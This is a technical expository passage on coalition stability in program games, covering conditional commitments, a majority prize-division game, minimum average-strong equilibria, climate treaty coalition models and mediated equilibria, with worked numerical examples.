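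Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, proves that players eventually reach an efficient outcome under a related mechanism. Each player submits two statements of the form "I will contribute this much if the others contribute at least that much in total". The mechanism picks at random among the profiles that agree with at least one statement from every player. If there are none, everyone falls back on a default such as the outcome without cooperation.

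Each player needs two statements, one to keep the current agreement in place and the other to propose a better one. With only one statement each, the players could get stuck at an agreement that all of them would like to improve. After each round, the mechanism replaces everyone's statements with the terms it has just selected and shows the players only those terms.

Oechssler assumes that players treat these terms as the others' next statements. Each player then switches only to statements that would not make them worse off if the others kept to theirs. Players also avoid any statement that could lead to a new agreement that is worse for them, whatever the others propose. Oechssler proves that, under these assumptions and with finitely many possible contributions, the process reaches efficient outcomes and stays there. The players do not need to know each other's preferences, and some may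 not care about the others' contributions at all. But the process can be slow, because it depends on the right proposals coming up by chance.

Conditional offers of this kind have also worked in practice. Oechssler reports that earlier versions succeeded in laboratory groups of up to 15 people. A fundraiser for Ukraine raised more than €60,000. Each participant chose a number of euros and promised to donate it if at least that many people promised to donate at least as much.

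Oechssler's theorem does not rule out deviations by groups, because an efficient outcome need not be in the core. In the unequal cartel, for example, once the three firms have agreed on cuts of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.05, no firm can earn more without another earning less, so Oechssler's process stops there. Under Heitzig's mechanism, firms 1 and 2 could still abandon that agreement for one between themselves.

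## Dividing a prize by majority: a game with no strong equilibrium

The three firms had an outcome that no group wanted to leave, and so did the three countries. Such an outcome may not exist when a group can gain just by excluding someone.

Three players divide a prize of 1. Each player either names a partner and proposes a way to split the prize between the two of them, or proposes equal shares for all three. If two players name each other and propose the same split, they divide the whole prize that way. If all three propose equal shares, each gets a third. In every other case, nobody gets anything.

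### Why some pair can always gain

Suppose the players agree on payoffs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Players 2 and 3 get 0.5 between them, but if they name each other they can take 0.55 and 0.45. Under any agreement, the two players with the lowest payoffs can gain in this way, because they get at most two thirds of the prize between them and could split all of it. If the agreement uses random choices, the same is true of average payoffs.

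The core is therefore empty, whatever one assumes about outsiders, because the third player cannot affect two players who have named each other. For the same reason, no set of programs is a strong equilibrium. In the guessing game, an outsider's program could protect the agreement by predicting what the pair would do. Here the outsider has no action that hurts the pair, so even a perfect prediction would not help.

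Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where each player submits a rule that maps the others' actions to an action of their own. If the rules do not settle on an outcome, everyone gets the worst payoff in the game. With four or more players, this threat allows any outcome to survive deviations by one player, but it does not stop every group deviation. Their three-player example has no strong equilibrium, because from each outcome either one player or a pair can move to another outcome and gain. They also prove that a strong equilibrium exists if some outcome gives at least two players their highest payoff in the game. The majority game does not meet this condition, since only one player can have the whole prize.

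Without programs, the game has no coalition-proof equilibrium either. When all three players name equal shares, two of them can switch to half each. Neither then gains by changing again alone, because the third player is still naming equal shares. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* proves that no outcome is coalition-proof in a closely related game, where three players vote on how to rank themselves. If at least two votes agree, the player ranked first gets 3 coins, the second gets 2 and the third gets none.

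The proof starts from any outcome that no single player can improve on, including outcomes that use a shared coin. The two players with the lowest payoffs average less than 3 and less than 2 coins, so both gain by voting for a ranking that gives them 3 and 2. The player who gets 3 cannot do better, and the player who gets 2 could do better only by voting with the outsider. But then the player who gets 2 could also have gained by deviating alone from the original outcome.

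### A program that rewards betrayal

Programs change this result, because the outsider's program can offer one member of the pair a better deal. The following construction is a short derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem. All three players submit the same program, which compares the other two texts with its own:

1. If both match, it names equal shares.
2. If only one matches, it names that player as its partner, with half the prize each.
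3. If neither matches, it looks for a betrayal program, checking the lower-numbered player first. If it finds one, it names that player, with 0.99 for them and 0.01 for itself. If it finds none, it names equal shares.

The betrayal program is a fixed text with a single instruction. When player 1 betrays player 2, it names player 3 as the partner and proposes a split of 0.99 for player 1 and 0.01 for player 3. The common program stores one such text for each possible betrayer and outsider, so it needs only equality tests.

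The table shows what happens when player 3 keeps the common program.

| Player 1 submits | Player 2 submits | Payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Common program | Common program | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Common program | Any other program | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Any other program | Common program | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Names player 2, half each | Names player 1, half each | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Betrayal program | Anything except the common program | 0.99, 0, 0.01 |
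| Names player 2, half each | Betrayal program | 0, 0.99, 0.01 |

To show that equal division is coalition-proof, one has to check coalitions of every size:

- **One player.** The other two programs name each other, so a lone deviator gets 0 instead of a third.
- **Two players.** If only one of them actually changes their text, that player gets 0. Suppose both change and both get more than a third. The lower-numbered one then gets less than two thirds, and can get 0.99 by switching to the betrayal program. The deal is therefore not self-enforcing. This applies to all three pairs, and to deals that use random choices.
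- **Three players.** They cannot all get more than a third, because the prize is only 1.

The recursion ends with pairs, because the only smaller groups within a pair are its two members. Every deal that benefits both members fails because one of them would leave it, so equal division also passes the stricter semi-strong test. It is still not a strong equilibrium. Heitzig's proof that the semi-strong and strong tests agree relies on contributions that never hurt other players, but in this game naming a partner hurts whoever is left out.

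A pair cannot prevent the betrayal with conditional code. In the prisoner's dilemma, a copy-matching program deters a partner from leaving because it can stop cooperating. In the majority game, a player whose partner has left cannot punish the partner by refusing to cooperate, since the betrayer and the outsider can take the prize without that player.

The reward does not have to depend on a special text. A member of the pair can go back to the common program, which makes the other member the lone deviator and gives the one who returned half the prize. This breaks every deal except an equal split. The equal split can be broken too if the prize is divided unequally after a lone deviation. Suppose that player 1 then gets two thirds when paired with player 3, player 3 gets two thirds when paired with player 2, and player 2 gets two thirds when paired with player 1. Each possible pair of deviators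 then has one member who can get two thirds by returning. To keep that member, the deal would have to leave the other with no more than a third.

The betrayal program protects unfair agreements just as well as fair ones. Suppose the agreement gives players 1 and 2 half each and player 3 nothing, and players 2 and 3 find a deal that benefits both. If player 2's share of the deal is less than 0.99, player 2 can betray player 3. If it is 0.99 or more, player 3 gets at most 0.01 and can betray player 2. The program protects even an agreement that gives the whole prize to one player in the same way.

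### Adding an action instead of writing code

The program has the same effect as betrayal in the second pirate game of Geffner and Tennenholtz, where either of two defecting pirates could kill the other and keep the treasure. They prove that if payoffs have an upper and a lower limit, a designer can take any Nash equilibrium and make it semi-strong in a larger game, which keeps the original actions and payoffs but adds new actions with suitable payoffs.

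If the equilibrium involves no random choices, the designer needs to add only one action for each player, which reports that someone else has deviated. The payoffs are:

- If exactly one player reports and someone else has deviated, the reporter gets 1 more than the highest payoff in the original game. Each deviator gets 1 less than the lowest, and players who kept to the equilibrium get their equilibrium payoffs.
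- If exactly one player reports and nobody else has deviated, the reporter gets 1 less than the lowest payoff. The others get their equilibrium payoffs.
- If two or more players report, every reporter and every other deviator gets 1 less than the lowest payoff. The others get their equilibrium payoffs.

Nobody gains by reporting when the others keep to the equilibrium. Suppose a group deviates and all its members gain. None of them can be reporting, because either the reporter or the other deviators would then lose. At least two members must have changed their actions, since one player could not have gained alone. Any one of these members can therefore switch to reporting, still have another deviator to report, and get more than any payoff in the original game.

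Deviations are harder to detect when players choose at random. Geffner and Tennenholtz describe a game in which each player picks 0 or 1 and wins if at least half the players made the same choice. Everyone tossing a coin is an equilibrium, but then neither choice is evidence of a deviation. To solve this, they let players bet on what others will do. A correct bet rewards the player who made it and punishes the player whose action it predicted, while a wrong bet penalizes the player who made it. They set the stakes so that in any coalition whose members all gain, at least one member would rather bet on a partner or change their own play. Programs that compare each other's texts avoid this difficulty, because they can detect a changed text even if the original program tosses a coin.

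A designer can also make the chosen equilibrium attractive. If players' private information is independent or absent, every player does at least as well in that equilibrium as in any other equilibrium of the extended game. If their information is correlated, every group of two or more players has at least as high a total payoff there as in any other equilibrium, so at most one player can prefer another equilibrium. Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions*, concede that other equilibria may remain, but cite experiments in which people tend to choose the one that is best for everyone. The players in the majority game cannot use code to make equal division the best equilibrium for everyone, because half each for players 1 and 2 is also stable under a suitable program, and those two prefer it.

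Being able to change payoffs gives the designer more power. Payoffs in the majority game range from 0 to 1, but if players 1 and 2 agree to split the prize and player 1 reports instead, player 1 gets 2, player 2 gets −1 and player 3 gets 1/3. These add up to 4/3, so someone has to supply more than the prize is worth. Players who write a reward into their code can use only outcomes that the base game already allows, so the betrayer's 0.99 comes out of what the abandoned partner would have received.

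Some games have no such outcome. In the guessing game, players 1 and 2 always have the same payoff, so player 3's program cannot reward one of them for leaving the other. If that program only compares texts, the pair can gain by choosing sides. Neither can then gain by abandoning their best joint reply alone, because any change that raised one payoff would raise the other too. No program that only compares texts can make that agreement coalition-proof, but a designer can by adding actions that raise one member's payoff and lower the other's.

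Geffner and Tennenholtz also suggest that the designer could bluff about the extra actions, because players would never use them. A bluff would not work in a program game because the pair can read the outsider's code, so the code has to contain the offer to a betrayer.

### Deviators who can bind themselves

The defence of equal division works only if each member of a pair is free to switch to the betrayal program. Bernheim and colleagues designed the coalition-proof test for players who can talk but cannot make binding commitments. That restriction may not apply here, because the purpose of a program is to commit the player who submits it. If players can commit to a program, two of them may also be able to commit to each other.

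They could do so with a contract that penalizes betrayal. A player who has agreed to half the prize gains 0.49 by accepting the outsider's offer of 0.99, so a penalty of more than 0.49 prevents the betrayal. A penalty above 0.5 would make any offer unprofitable to accept, because the outsider cannot promise more than the whole prize. The players could also let one person submit both programs. Neither arrangement has to appear in the code, and the outsider's program could not undo either arrangement even if it appeared there.

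If players 1 and 2 could make an enforceable promise to share the proceeds, they could even use the reward against the outsider. Player 1 could run the betrayal program, collect 0.99 and pay half to player 2, leaving each with 0.495, whereas without enforcement player 1 would keep the full 0.99.

If every pair can bind itself, strong equilibrium is the right test, and no agreement passes it. The outcome then depends on which two players sign first. Once they have signed a contract that they can cancel only by mutual consent, the third player cannot lure them out of it, because the pair already has the whole prize and no new division can make both of them better off.

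Moldovanu models bargaining in which accepted proposals are final. One player proposes a coalition and a division, and a player who rejects the proposal makes the next one. When the core is empty, the payoffs that any two players insist on in a coalition-proof equilibrium must add up to exactly what that pair can obtain. In the majority game, each player therefore insists on half, and the player left out gets nothing. The theory does not determine which player is left out. In one of Moldovanu's equilibria, player 1 proposes to player 2, player 2 to player 3 and player 3 to player 1, so the outcome depends on who starts. If the starting player is chosen at random, each player gets a third on average, but one of them always gets nothing.

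More generally, Ray and Vohra (2025) say that economists have no widely applicable account of how a group divides a surplus when smaller coalitions of two or more have alternatives of their own.

### Minimising the incentive to deviate

If every agreement tempts some coalition, one can still look for the agreement that tempts coalitions least. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* proposes to measure the temptation by the average gain per member:

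coalition exploitability = the largest value, over all coalitions and all their joint deviations, of (total gain of the members) / (number of members).

A minimum average-strong equilibrium (MASE) is a plan that minimizes this number. The plan may use a shared random signal to coordinate the players' actions.

Such a plan always exists in a game with finitely many actions. Exploitability is a continuous function of the probabilities in the plan, and the set of possible probabilities is closed and bounded, so exploitability has a minimum by the Weierstrass theorem.

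In the majority game, equal division is a MASE. Any two players together receive two thirds of the prize and could take all of it, so their average gain is 1/6. No plan can reduce the largest average gain below 1/6, because the two players with the lowest payoffs never have more than two thirds between them.

*Stability Scores* earlier proposed counting the coalitions of each size that can gain, without measuring how much they gain. The two methods rank the divisions in opposite orders. In each row of the table, any player left out of the deal names equal shares, and neither a single player nor all three together can gain.

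| Payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 | Number of pairs that can gain | Largest average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 1/6 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The most unequal division, in which one player has the whole prize, leaves the fewest coalitions that would deviate, because that player will not join any. But the other two players have the most to gain from deviating together.

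A MASE need not be an ordinary equilibrium. The paper's prisoner's dilemma uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each divided by five. In the undivided units, the MASE picks one player at random to defect while the other cooperates, so each averages 2.5. A player who always defected instead would average 3, and the pair would get 3 each by always cooperating, so the exploitability is 0.5. By comparison, the pair could gain 2 each by switching from mutual defection to cooperation, and a lone defector could gain 2 by deviating from mutual cooperation. The MASE therefore reduces the temptation to defect but doesn't remove it. Copy-matching programs remove it completely and give each player 3.

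Finding a MASE can take a lot of computation. A linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, can find one, but it needs a variable for every combination of actions. If the players of the majority game may split the prize only in hundredths, each has 203 possible actions, and the program needs about 8.4 million variables. The number of variables grows exponentially with the number of players. In games with many players and compact descriptions, closely approximating a MASE is NP-hard, even when only single players can deviate. Ordinary equilibrium concepts that allow a shared signal are easier to compute because they require only that no player's gain exceeds zero, whereas a MASE requires the smallest possible gain.

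The paper gives a faster algorithm for games in which each player's payoff depends on only a few others. It draws a graph that links two players whenever their actions both affect the same player's payoff. The running time is exponential in the graph's treewidth, which is low for tree-like graphs, rather than in the number of players. But it is also proportional to the number of coalitions considered, and n players can form 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions. The paper therefore considers only single players and pairs in its larger experiments. In the majority game, every player affects every other, so the graph links every pair of players and has no structure that the algorithm can use.

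For some games, researchers can avoid the problem of existence. Kapron and Samieefar (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, consider games in which payoffs are concave in the joint choices of any group up to a fixed size. They show that finding an approximate strong or coalition-proof equilibrium against deviations by such groups is about as hard as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium. Payoffs in the majority game are not concave in this way, because a slight mismatch between two players' proposals reduces both their payoffs to zero.

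Using the average gain also has the drawback that a coalition counts as tempted whenever its total payoff rises, even if some members lose. The measure therefore assumes that the winners can compensate the losers. A measure closer to strong equilibrium would use the smallest gain of any member, but the paper shows that this version is NP-hard to approximate even when there are few enough action combinations to list.

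MASE also doesn't depend on whether a deviation would last. Equal division has an exploitability of 1/6 in the majority game whether or not the programs reward betrayal, because a pair can take the whole prize in either case. Under MASE, coalitions must also decide whether to deviate before they see the shared signal. A lottery that picks one of the three pairs to split the prize gives each player a third on average, so it is a MASE as well. After the draw, though, the player left out and either winner have half the prize between them, and could gain an average of 1/4 each by taking all of it.

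## A climate treaty whose remaining members revise their efforts

So far, the players who kept to an agreement could not change their programs after others deviated. Economists who study environmental treaties often assume instead that when a country leaves, the remaining countries choose whatever efforts now suit them best.

The two assumptions give very different results in a simple game. Each of n identical countries chooses its abatement, the amount by which it cuts its emissions, and gets

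payoff = total abatement − (own abatement)² / 2.

Each unit of abatement gives every country a benefit of 1, and abating q units costs a country q²/2, so its marginal cost is q. A country acting alone therefore abates 1 unit, whatever the others do. If s countries choose jointly, each abates s units, because each unit benefits the group by s. With ten countries and no treaty, each abates 1 unit and gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If all ten cooperate, each abates 10 units and gets 100 − 50 = 50.

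### Why the treaty stops at three

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization, works through a game of this form, in which treaty members maximise their joint payoff and every other country maximises its own. The treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no other country wants to join.

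Suppose a treaty has s members and one leaves. The leaver reduces its abatement from s to 1. The remaining members now have only s − 1 payoffs to consider, so each reduces its abatement by 1. This affects the leaver in two ways:

- Its own costs fall by s²/2 − 1/2, which equals (s − 1)(s + 1)/2.
- Total abatement falls by s − 1 because of its own cut and by another s − 1 because of the others' cuts, so it loses 2(s − 1).

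The gain from leaving is therefore

(s − 1)(s + 1)/2 − 2(s − 1) = (s − 1)(s − 3)/2.

This is negative for a treaty of two, zero for a treaty of three and positive for any larger treaty, so no treaty of more than three members is stable. The result does not depend on the number of countries n, because non-members abate 1 before and after the departure.

| Members (n = 10) | Payoff per member | Payoff per non-member | Gain from leaving |
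|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 31.5 |

A treaty of two is also stable, since a third country would get 11.5 whether it joined or not. Barrett assumes that an indifferent country joins, which makes three the predicted size. The treaty of three raises the ten countries' combined payoff from 95 to 143, compared with 500 under full cooperation.

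The number three depends on the payoff function. With other benefits and costs, Barrett finds stable treaties of every size from no members to all countries. Treaties among many countries still achieve little, because a large treaty is stable only when full cooperation would add little to what countries do anyway.

The Montreal Protocol, an apparent counterexample that nearly every country has joined to protect the ozone layer, may not have achieved much more than countries would have done without it, judging from a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The estimate, cited in FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter of Barrett's report, was that the United States would receive about $1.4 trillion in benefits from meeting the protocol's obligations alone, at a cost of $21 billion. The protocol also bans trade in the restricted chemicals with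 non-members, a penalty that this game leaves out.

### The same game with all-or-nothing programs

Now let each of the ten countries submit a program that abates 10 if all ten texts match and 1 if they do not. If k countries rewrite their programs, the outsiders abate 1 each. The group's average payoff is highest when each of its members abates k, which gives

k²/2 + (10 − k).

For groups of one to nine countries, this is at most 41.5, and all ten together can average at most 50. No coalition can therefore make all its members better off, even if they can pay each other, so full cooperation is a strong equilibrium. The same holds for any n, because a group of k countries falls short of the cooperative payoff by at least (n − k)(n + k − 2)/2 per member.

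The departing countries have the same options in both models, and only the outsiders' response differs. The next table shows what each member of a departing group gets if the group chooses its best joint effort. The fourth column uses the predictions of *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001), which lets the outsiders split into new coalitions.

| Countries that leave | Outsiders keep abating 10 | Outsiders choose their best joint effort | Outsiders form new coalitions | Outsiders abate 1 each |
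|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5 | 81.5 | 65.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 82 | 66 | 66 | 10 |
| 3 | 74.5 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 68 | 44 | 34 | 14 |
| 5 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 50.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 |

A country that stays in the agreement gets 50. If the remaining members never respond to a departure, any group gains by leaving. If they choose their best joint effort, groups of up to three countries gain. If they form new coalitions, only single countries and pairs gain. If they all fall back to an effort of 1, no group gains.

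Barrett's assumption, in the third column, has the advantage that the remaining members lose nothing by responding to a departure. When one of ten countries leaves, the other nine reduce their abatement from 10 to 9 because that is now best for them, so the leaver can count on this mild punishment. The assumption also fits international law, under which states may leave a treaty and nobody can force the others to retaliate.

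### Outsiders who act individually

Chander and Tulkens assume that the outsiders also stop cooperating with each other and that each does what is best for itself. In this game each then abates 1, as in the last column, so full cooperation is in the core. Heitzig's three-country example relied on the same assumption.

Under the alpha-core and beta-core, the outsiders would respond more harshly by abating nothing, although each would rather abate 1. Rundshagen and Finus (2006) give this harsher assumption some foundation in *A Micro Foundation of Core Stability in Positive-Externality Coalition Games*, where they construct a game of coalition formation whose strong equilibria match those two cores when cooperation benefits outsiders.

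Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, argues that nine countries would stop cooperating with each other after a tenth leaves because countries care about the final outcome. Chander's later paper on cores models this as a repeated negotiation. In each round, every player announces whether it will cooperate. Those who say yes then decide whether to go ahead without the others or dissolve their coalition. If no coalition remains, the negotiation starts again.

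Suppose nine of the ten countries agree to join. They get 41.5 each by going ahead without the tenth. If they dissolve and the tenth country joins in the next round, they get 50 each. Dissolving is worthwhile as long as each of them loses less than 8.5 from the delay. The tenth country can foresee this, so it has no reason to hold out.

This is the best argument for Chander and Tulkens's assumption, but it depends on the holdout being able to return. If the tenth country has committed never to join, the nine gain nothing by waiting. Chander recognises that an irreversible refusal would let a country force the others to cooperate without it.

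### Coalitions that foresee further splits

In Ray and Vohra's model, refusals are irreversible. A country proposes a coalition, which forms if every invited country accepts. Its members then sign a binding agreement and leave the negotiation, and the remaining countries negotiate among themselves. Each coalition must therefore predict how the rest will divide into coalitions.

The predictions build up from small numbers:

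- Two countries cooperate, because each gets 2 together and 1.5 apart.
- With three, a country that stays alone knows that the other two will cooperate. It gets 4.5, the same as under full cooperation, and Ray and Vohra assume that it then prefers the larger coalition.
- With four, a country that stays alone can count on the other three to cooperate. It gets 9.5 instead of 8, so the four split into one and three.
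- With five, a country that left would face four others who split in this way. It would get only 10.5 and a departing pair only 11 each, so all five stay together and get 12.5.

The next numbers at which everyone cooperates are 8, 13 and 20. Ten countries split into a pair and a group of eight. Each country in the pair gets 66, and each of the eight gets 36.

A member of the group of eight gets 36. Under Barrett's rule, the other seven would stay together if one member left, so the leaver would get 53.5 and the group would break up. Under Ray and Vohra's rule, the seven would split into five and two, and the leaver would get 33.5, which is less than it gets by staying.

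Further splits thus protect much of the cooperation. The ten countries get a combined payoff of 420, compared with 143 under Barrett's three-member treaty. Ray and Vohra prove that the total in this game is always more than a third of the maximum, and that 100 countries form at most seven coalitions. Their model has the advantage that it derives the outsiders' response from the same motives as the original departure, whereas Barrett's model and Chander and Tulkens's model each fix that response in advance.

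### The objection to a programmed collapse

Ray and Vohra allow binding agreements within a coalition, but they reject as "clearly not credible" a rule that makes everyone else contribute nothing when a coalition leaves. In the ten-country game, if one country leaves, the all-or-nothing programs' response leaves all ten countries with 9.5 each. If the other nine could rewrite their programs, they would abate 9 each and get 41.5 each, while the leaver would get 81.5. All ten countries would therefore want to cancel the punishment, and a country that expects them to do so will leave.

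Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, turns this objection into a general condition. The countries that are supposed to punish a defector must not be able to do better, separately or together, by letting the defection pass. In the simplest version, each of N countries either cooperates, at a cost of c, or defects, and each cooperating country gives everyone a benefit of d. If one country defects, the others get d(N − 1) − c each by continuing to cooperate and 0 by stopping. They are willing to stop only if

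d(N − 1) ≤ c.

Under full cooperation each country gets dN − c, which by this condition cannot exceed d. Many countries can therefore sustain full cooperation only if each gains no more from it than one country's effort would bring that country. Barrett finds that, depending on c and d, full cooperation may be unsustainable with three countries or sustainable with 200.

A two-player prisoner's dilemma always meets the condition, because a player whose partner defects would rather defect too. The five-player public goods game with r = 3 does not meet it, because after one player free-rides, the other four get 2.4 each if they keep contributing and 1 each if they stop.

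Some real treaties contain collapse clauses, and the strictest ones in Barrett's report bind only a few countries. Under the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911, any of the four parties could give notice over an unresolved violation, and the whole treaty would end nine months later. A North Pacific fisheries convention between the United States, Canada and Japan ends if any of them withdraws. An agreement on locust control in the Near East, signed by 14 countries, ends only if fewer than three members remain. Barrett suggests that a harsher clause might not have been credible with so many members.

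### Why a submitted program can still deter

The reply is that the nine countries cannot reconsider in a program game. A program that detects a departure is already running, and its author cannot stop it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* notes that such commitments are credible to others because they can inspect the code.

No country has to act against its interest when it submits the all-or-nothing program, either. If the other nine have submitted it, a country that submits anything else gets at most 9.5.

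Still, the commitment has to come early enough. If one country can irrevocably publish a program that always abates 1 before the others have written theirs, the other nine do best by writing programs that abate 9 each. The early country then gets 81.5. The first coalition has the same advantage in Ray and Vohra's model. A norm of keeping promises would not remove this advantage. Barrett (1998) assumes that countries always comply with the treaties they sign and finds that compliance does not solve the free-rider problem, because nothing obliges countries to sign.

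The members can also write their programs so that punishing a departure lowers their own payoffs less. As with the graded response in the public goods game, the members outside the departing group do not have to withdraw completely. After k departures they can each abate up to (10 + k)/2, which holds the departing group's average payoff to 50.

| Countries that leave | Most that each outsider can abate | Payoff per outsider at that level | Payoff per outsider at their best joint effort |
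|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 35.4 | 41.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 34 | 36 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 33.4 | 33.5 |

After one departure, each of the nine would gain only about 6 by rewriting the program, compared with 32 under a full collapse. If four or more countries leave, the outsiders' best joint effort is already low enough to deter them. The credibility objection is therefore much weaker against a graded program, but members are still tempted to rewrite it when only a few countries leave.

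Programs can even include a way to avoid the punishment. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs with a renegotiation step. Each program computes what everyone's default programs would do. If the result is wasteful and all the programs name the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players prefer to include such a step under mild assumptions. One of these assumptions is that nobody punishes a program for offering to renegotiate.

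In the climate game, deterrence depends on which improvement the programs choose. If they replace the collapse with the best joint effort of the other nine countries, the leaver gets 81.5 and the threat no longer deters it. If they replace it with full cooperation by all ten, every country gets 50 and the leaver gains nothing by leaving. A leaver whose program refuses this improvement still faces the collapse.

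### Revision rights, speed and visibility

Who may revise a real agreement partly determines whether it behaves like Barrett's treaty or like a set of fixed programs. Requiring everyone's consent to a revision offers no protection here, because the country that leaves also gains when the others cancel the collapse. For the commitment to hold, the ten countries must be unable to cancel the collapse even unanimously, or cancelling it must require approval from someone who does not benefit. The locust agreement between Afghanistan, India, Iran and Pakistan shows how a revision right can weaken a collapse clause. It ends when membership falls below three, unless the remaining two members decide to continue and the FAO's conference approves.

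The outcome also depends on whether the leaver can revise its decision. If it can return and little is lost by waiting, Chander's argument for dissolving a partial coalition applies. If it cannot, perhaps because it has built factories that would be too expensive to convert, Ray and Vohra's division into coalitions is more likely to last. Ray and Vohra also consider departures that countries can reverse in return for payment. After the split into two and eight, full cooperation would add 80 to the combined payoff. Payments could then give each country in the pair 70 and each of the eight 45, so all ten would gain. But the pair can demand this payment only because it left first, so the possibility of a later deal makes leaving more attractive.

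The speed of updates determines how long a punishment lasts. Suppose a country leaves the ten-country agreement, and the other nine fall back to abating 1 each, then later rewrite their programs to abate 9 each. The leaver averages 9.5 during the collapse and 81.5 afterwards, so it loses overall only if the collapse lasts for more than 7/16, or about 44%, of the period it cares about. An annual treaty conference could leave a collapse in place for a year, while software that its owners can replace within minutes might offer almost no deterrence. Fast updates can also help the leaver directly, because it gets 90.5 if it can show the common text, wait for the others to commit to abating 10, and then switch to 1.

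Deterrence also requires that programs can see each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program only a belief about what the other player has submitted. If that belief doesn't depend on what the other player submits, the program game reduces to the base game, and in the climate game every country would abate 1. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium.

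For the treaty, the outsiders' programs must be able to detect a departure, and a country thinking of leaving must be able to read how they will respond and know whether that code can still be changed. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries could write climate bills that take effect depending on the terms of other countries' bills, or make similar commitments through smart contracts, which are programs run on a blockchain. A bill is easy to read, but the legislature that passed it can usually repeal it. A smart contract may be harder to change, unless its owner has kept the power to replace it.

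## A mediator that plays for those who sign up

Players can also bind themselves by handing their move to someone else. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed this in 2006 as a protection against group deviations. Their mediator is a reliable party that offers to play for anyone who signs up, following a rule it announces in advance. The rule can depend on who has signed up. Signing up is optional, and anyone who doesn't sign up chooses their own action in the base game.

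Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* gives the simplest example, a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. The mediator cooperates for both players if both sign, and defects for a player who signs alone. Signing is a strong equilibrium of the game with the mediator, for the same reason that submitting copy-matching programs is a strong equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz call the outcome a strong mediated equilibrium. Their definition allows the members of a deviating coalition to coordinate with a shared coin.

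### Three jobs and two machines

With three players, the mediator can also share out an unpleasant task. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues describe such a game in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, shown here with three players and convenient numbers. Each player chooses one of two machines to run a computing job. The slow machine always takes 12 minutes. The fast machine finishes immediately if one or two jobs use it, but takes 10 minutes if all three do.

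The fast machine is better for each player whatever the others do, so without a mediator all three use it and wait 10 minutes each. If one of them switched to the slow machine, the total wait would fall from 30 minutes to 12, but the player who switched would wait longer.

If all three sign, the mediator picks one of them at random for the slow machine and sends the other two to the fast one. Each player then waits 4 minutes on average. If only one or two sign, it sends them to the fast machine. The table shows the best a group can do by refusing to sign.

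| Players who refuse | Their best joint choice | Their average wait in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast machine | 10 |
| 2 | One on each machine | 6 |
| 3 | One on the slow machine, two on the fast one | 4 |

No group can bring its average wait below 4 minutes, so at least one member of any group does not gain. Payments between members would not change this. Davis and colleagues consider only single players who leave, but here the same mediator deters every coalition.

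### Signing up compared with submitting a common program

The mediator works like the common program that compares all the texts before it acts. Both respond only to which players have left the agreement, so a coalition faces one fixed punishment, as in the beta test. In the guessing game, a mediator playing for player 3 would have to guess a side blindly, and the pair would still get 2.5 each.

Letting players send the mediator more detailed messages does not expand the set of strong mediated equilibria. Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022) report in *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* that Monderer and Tennenholtz proved a mediator needs only one possible message, which amounts to a signature, to achieve all of them. Messages that nobody uses in equilibrium only give a deviating coalition more options.

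A mediator can make a single random draw for all the signers, while programs in Tennenholtz's language each toss their own coin. If the three players in the machine game each chose the slow machine independently with the same probability, the best probability would be about 37%. They would then wait 6.9 minutes on average instead of 4, because sometimes two or three of them would choose the slow machine and sometimes none would. A program that always assigned the slow machine to player 1 would fail too, because player 1 would wait 12 minutes and could cut this to 10 by leaving. Programs with a shared source of random numbers could match the mediator.

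Signing also doesn't require anyone to read code, so a willing participant can't be mistaken for a deviator because of a stray blank line. But players who refuse to sign reveal only their refusal, so the mediator can't predict their actions from their code, as a program that analyses or simulates other programs sometimes can.

In return, everyone has to trust the mediator, which can misplay every signer's move at once if it is corrupt. But it may fail by accident less often. With a 2% failure rate, a single mediator works 98% of the time, provided all fifty players manage to sign, while the all-or-nothing test among fifty programs works 36% of the time.

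### Which symmetric games have a safe agreement

Monderer and Tennenholtz's main existence results concern symmetric games, in which all players have the same actions and their roles are interchangeable. Tennenholtz summarises two of them:

- If a symmetric game has a nonempty core, it has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff.
- If k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k) divides the number of players n, a symmetric game has an outcome with the highest possible total payoff that a mediator can protect against coalitions of up to k players.

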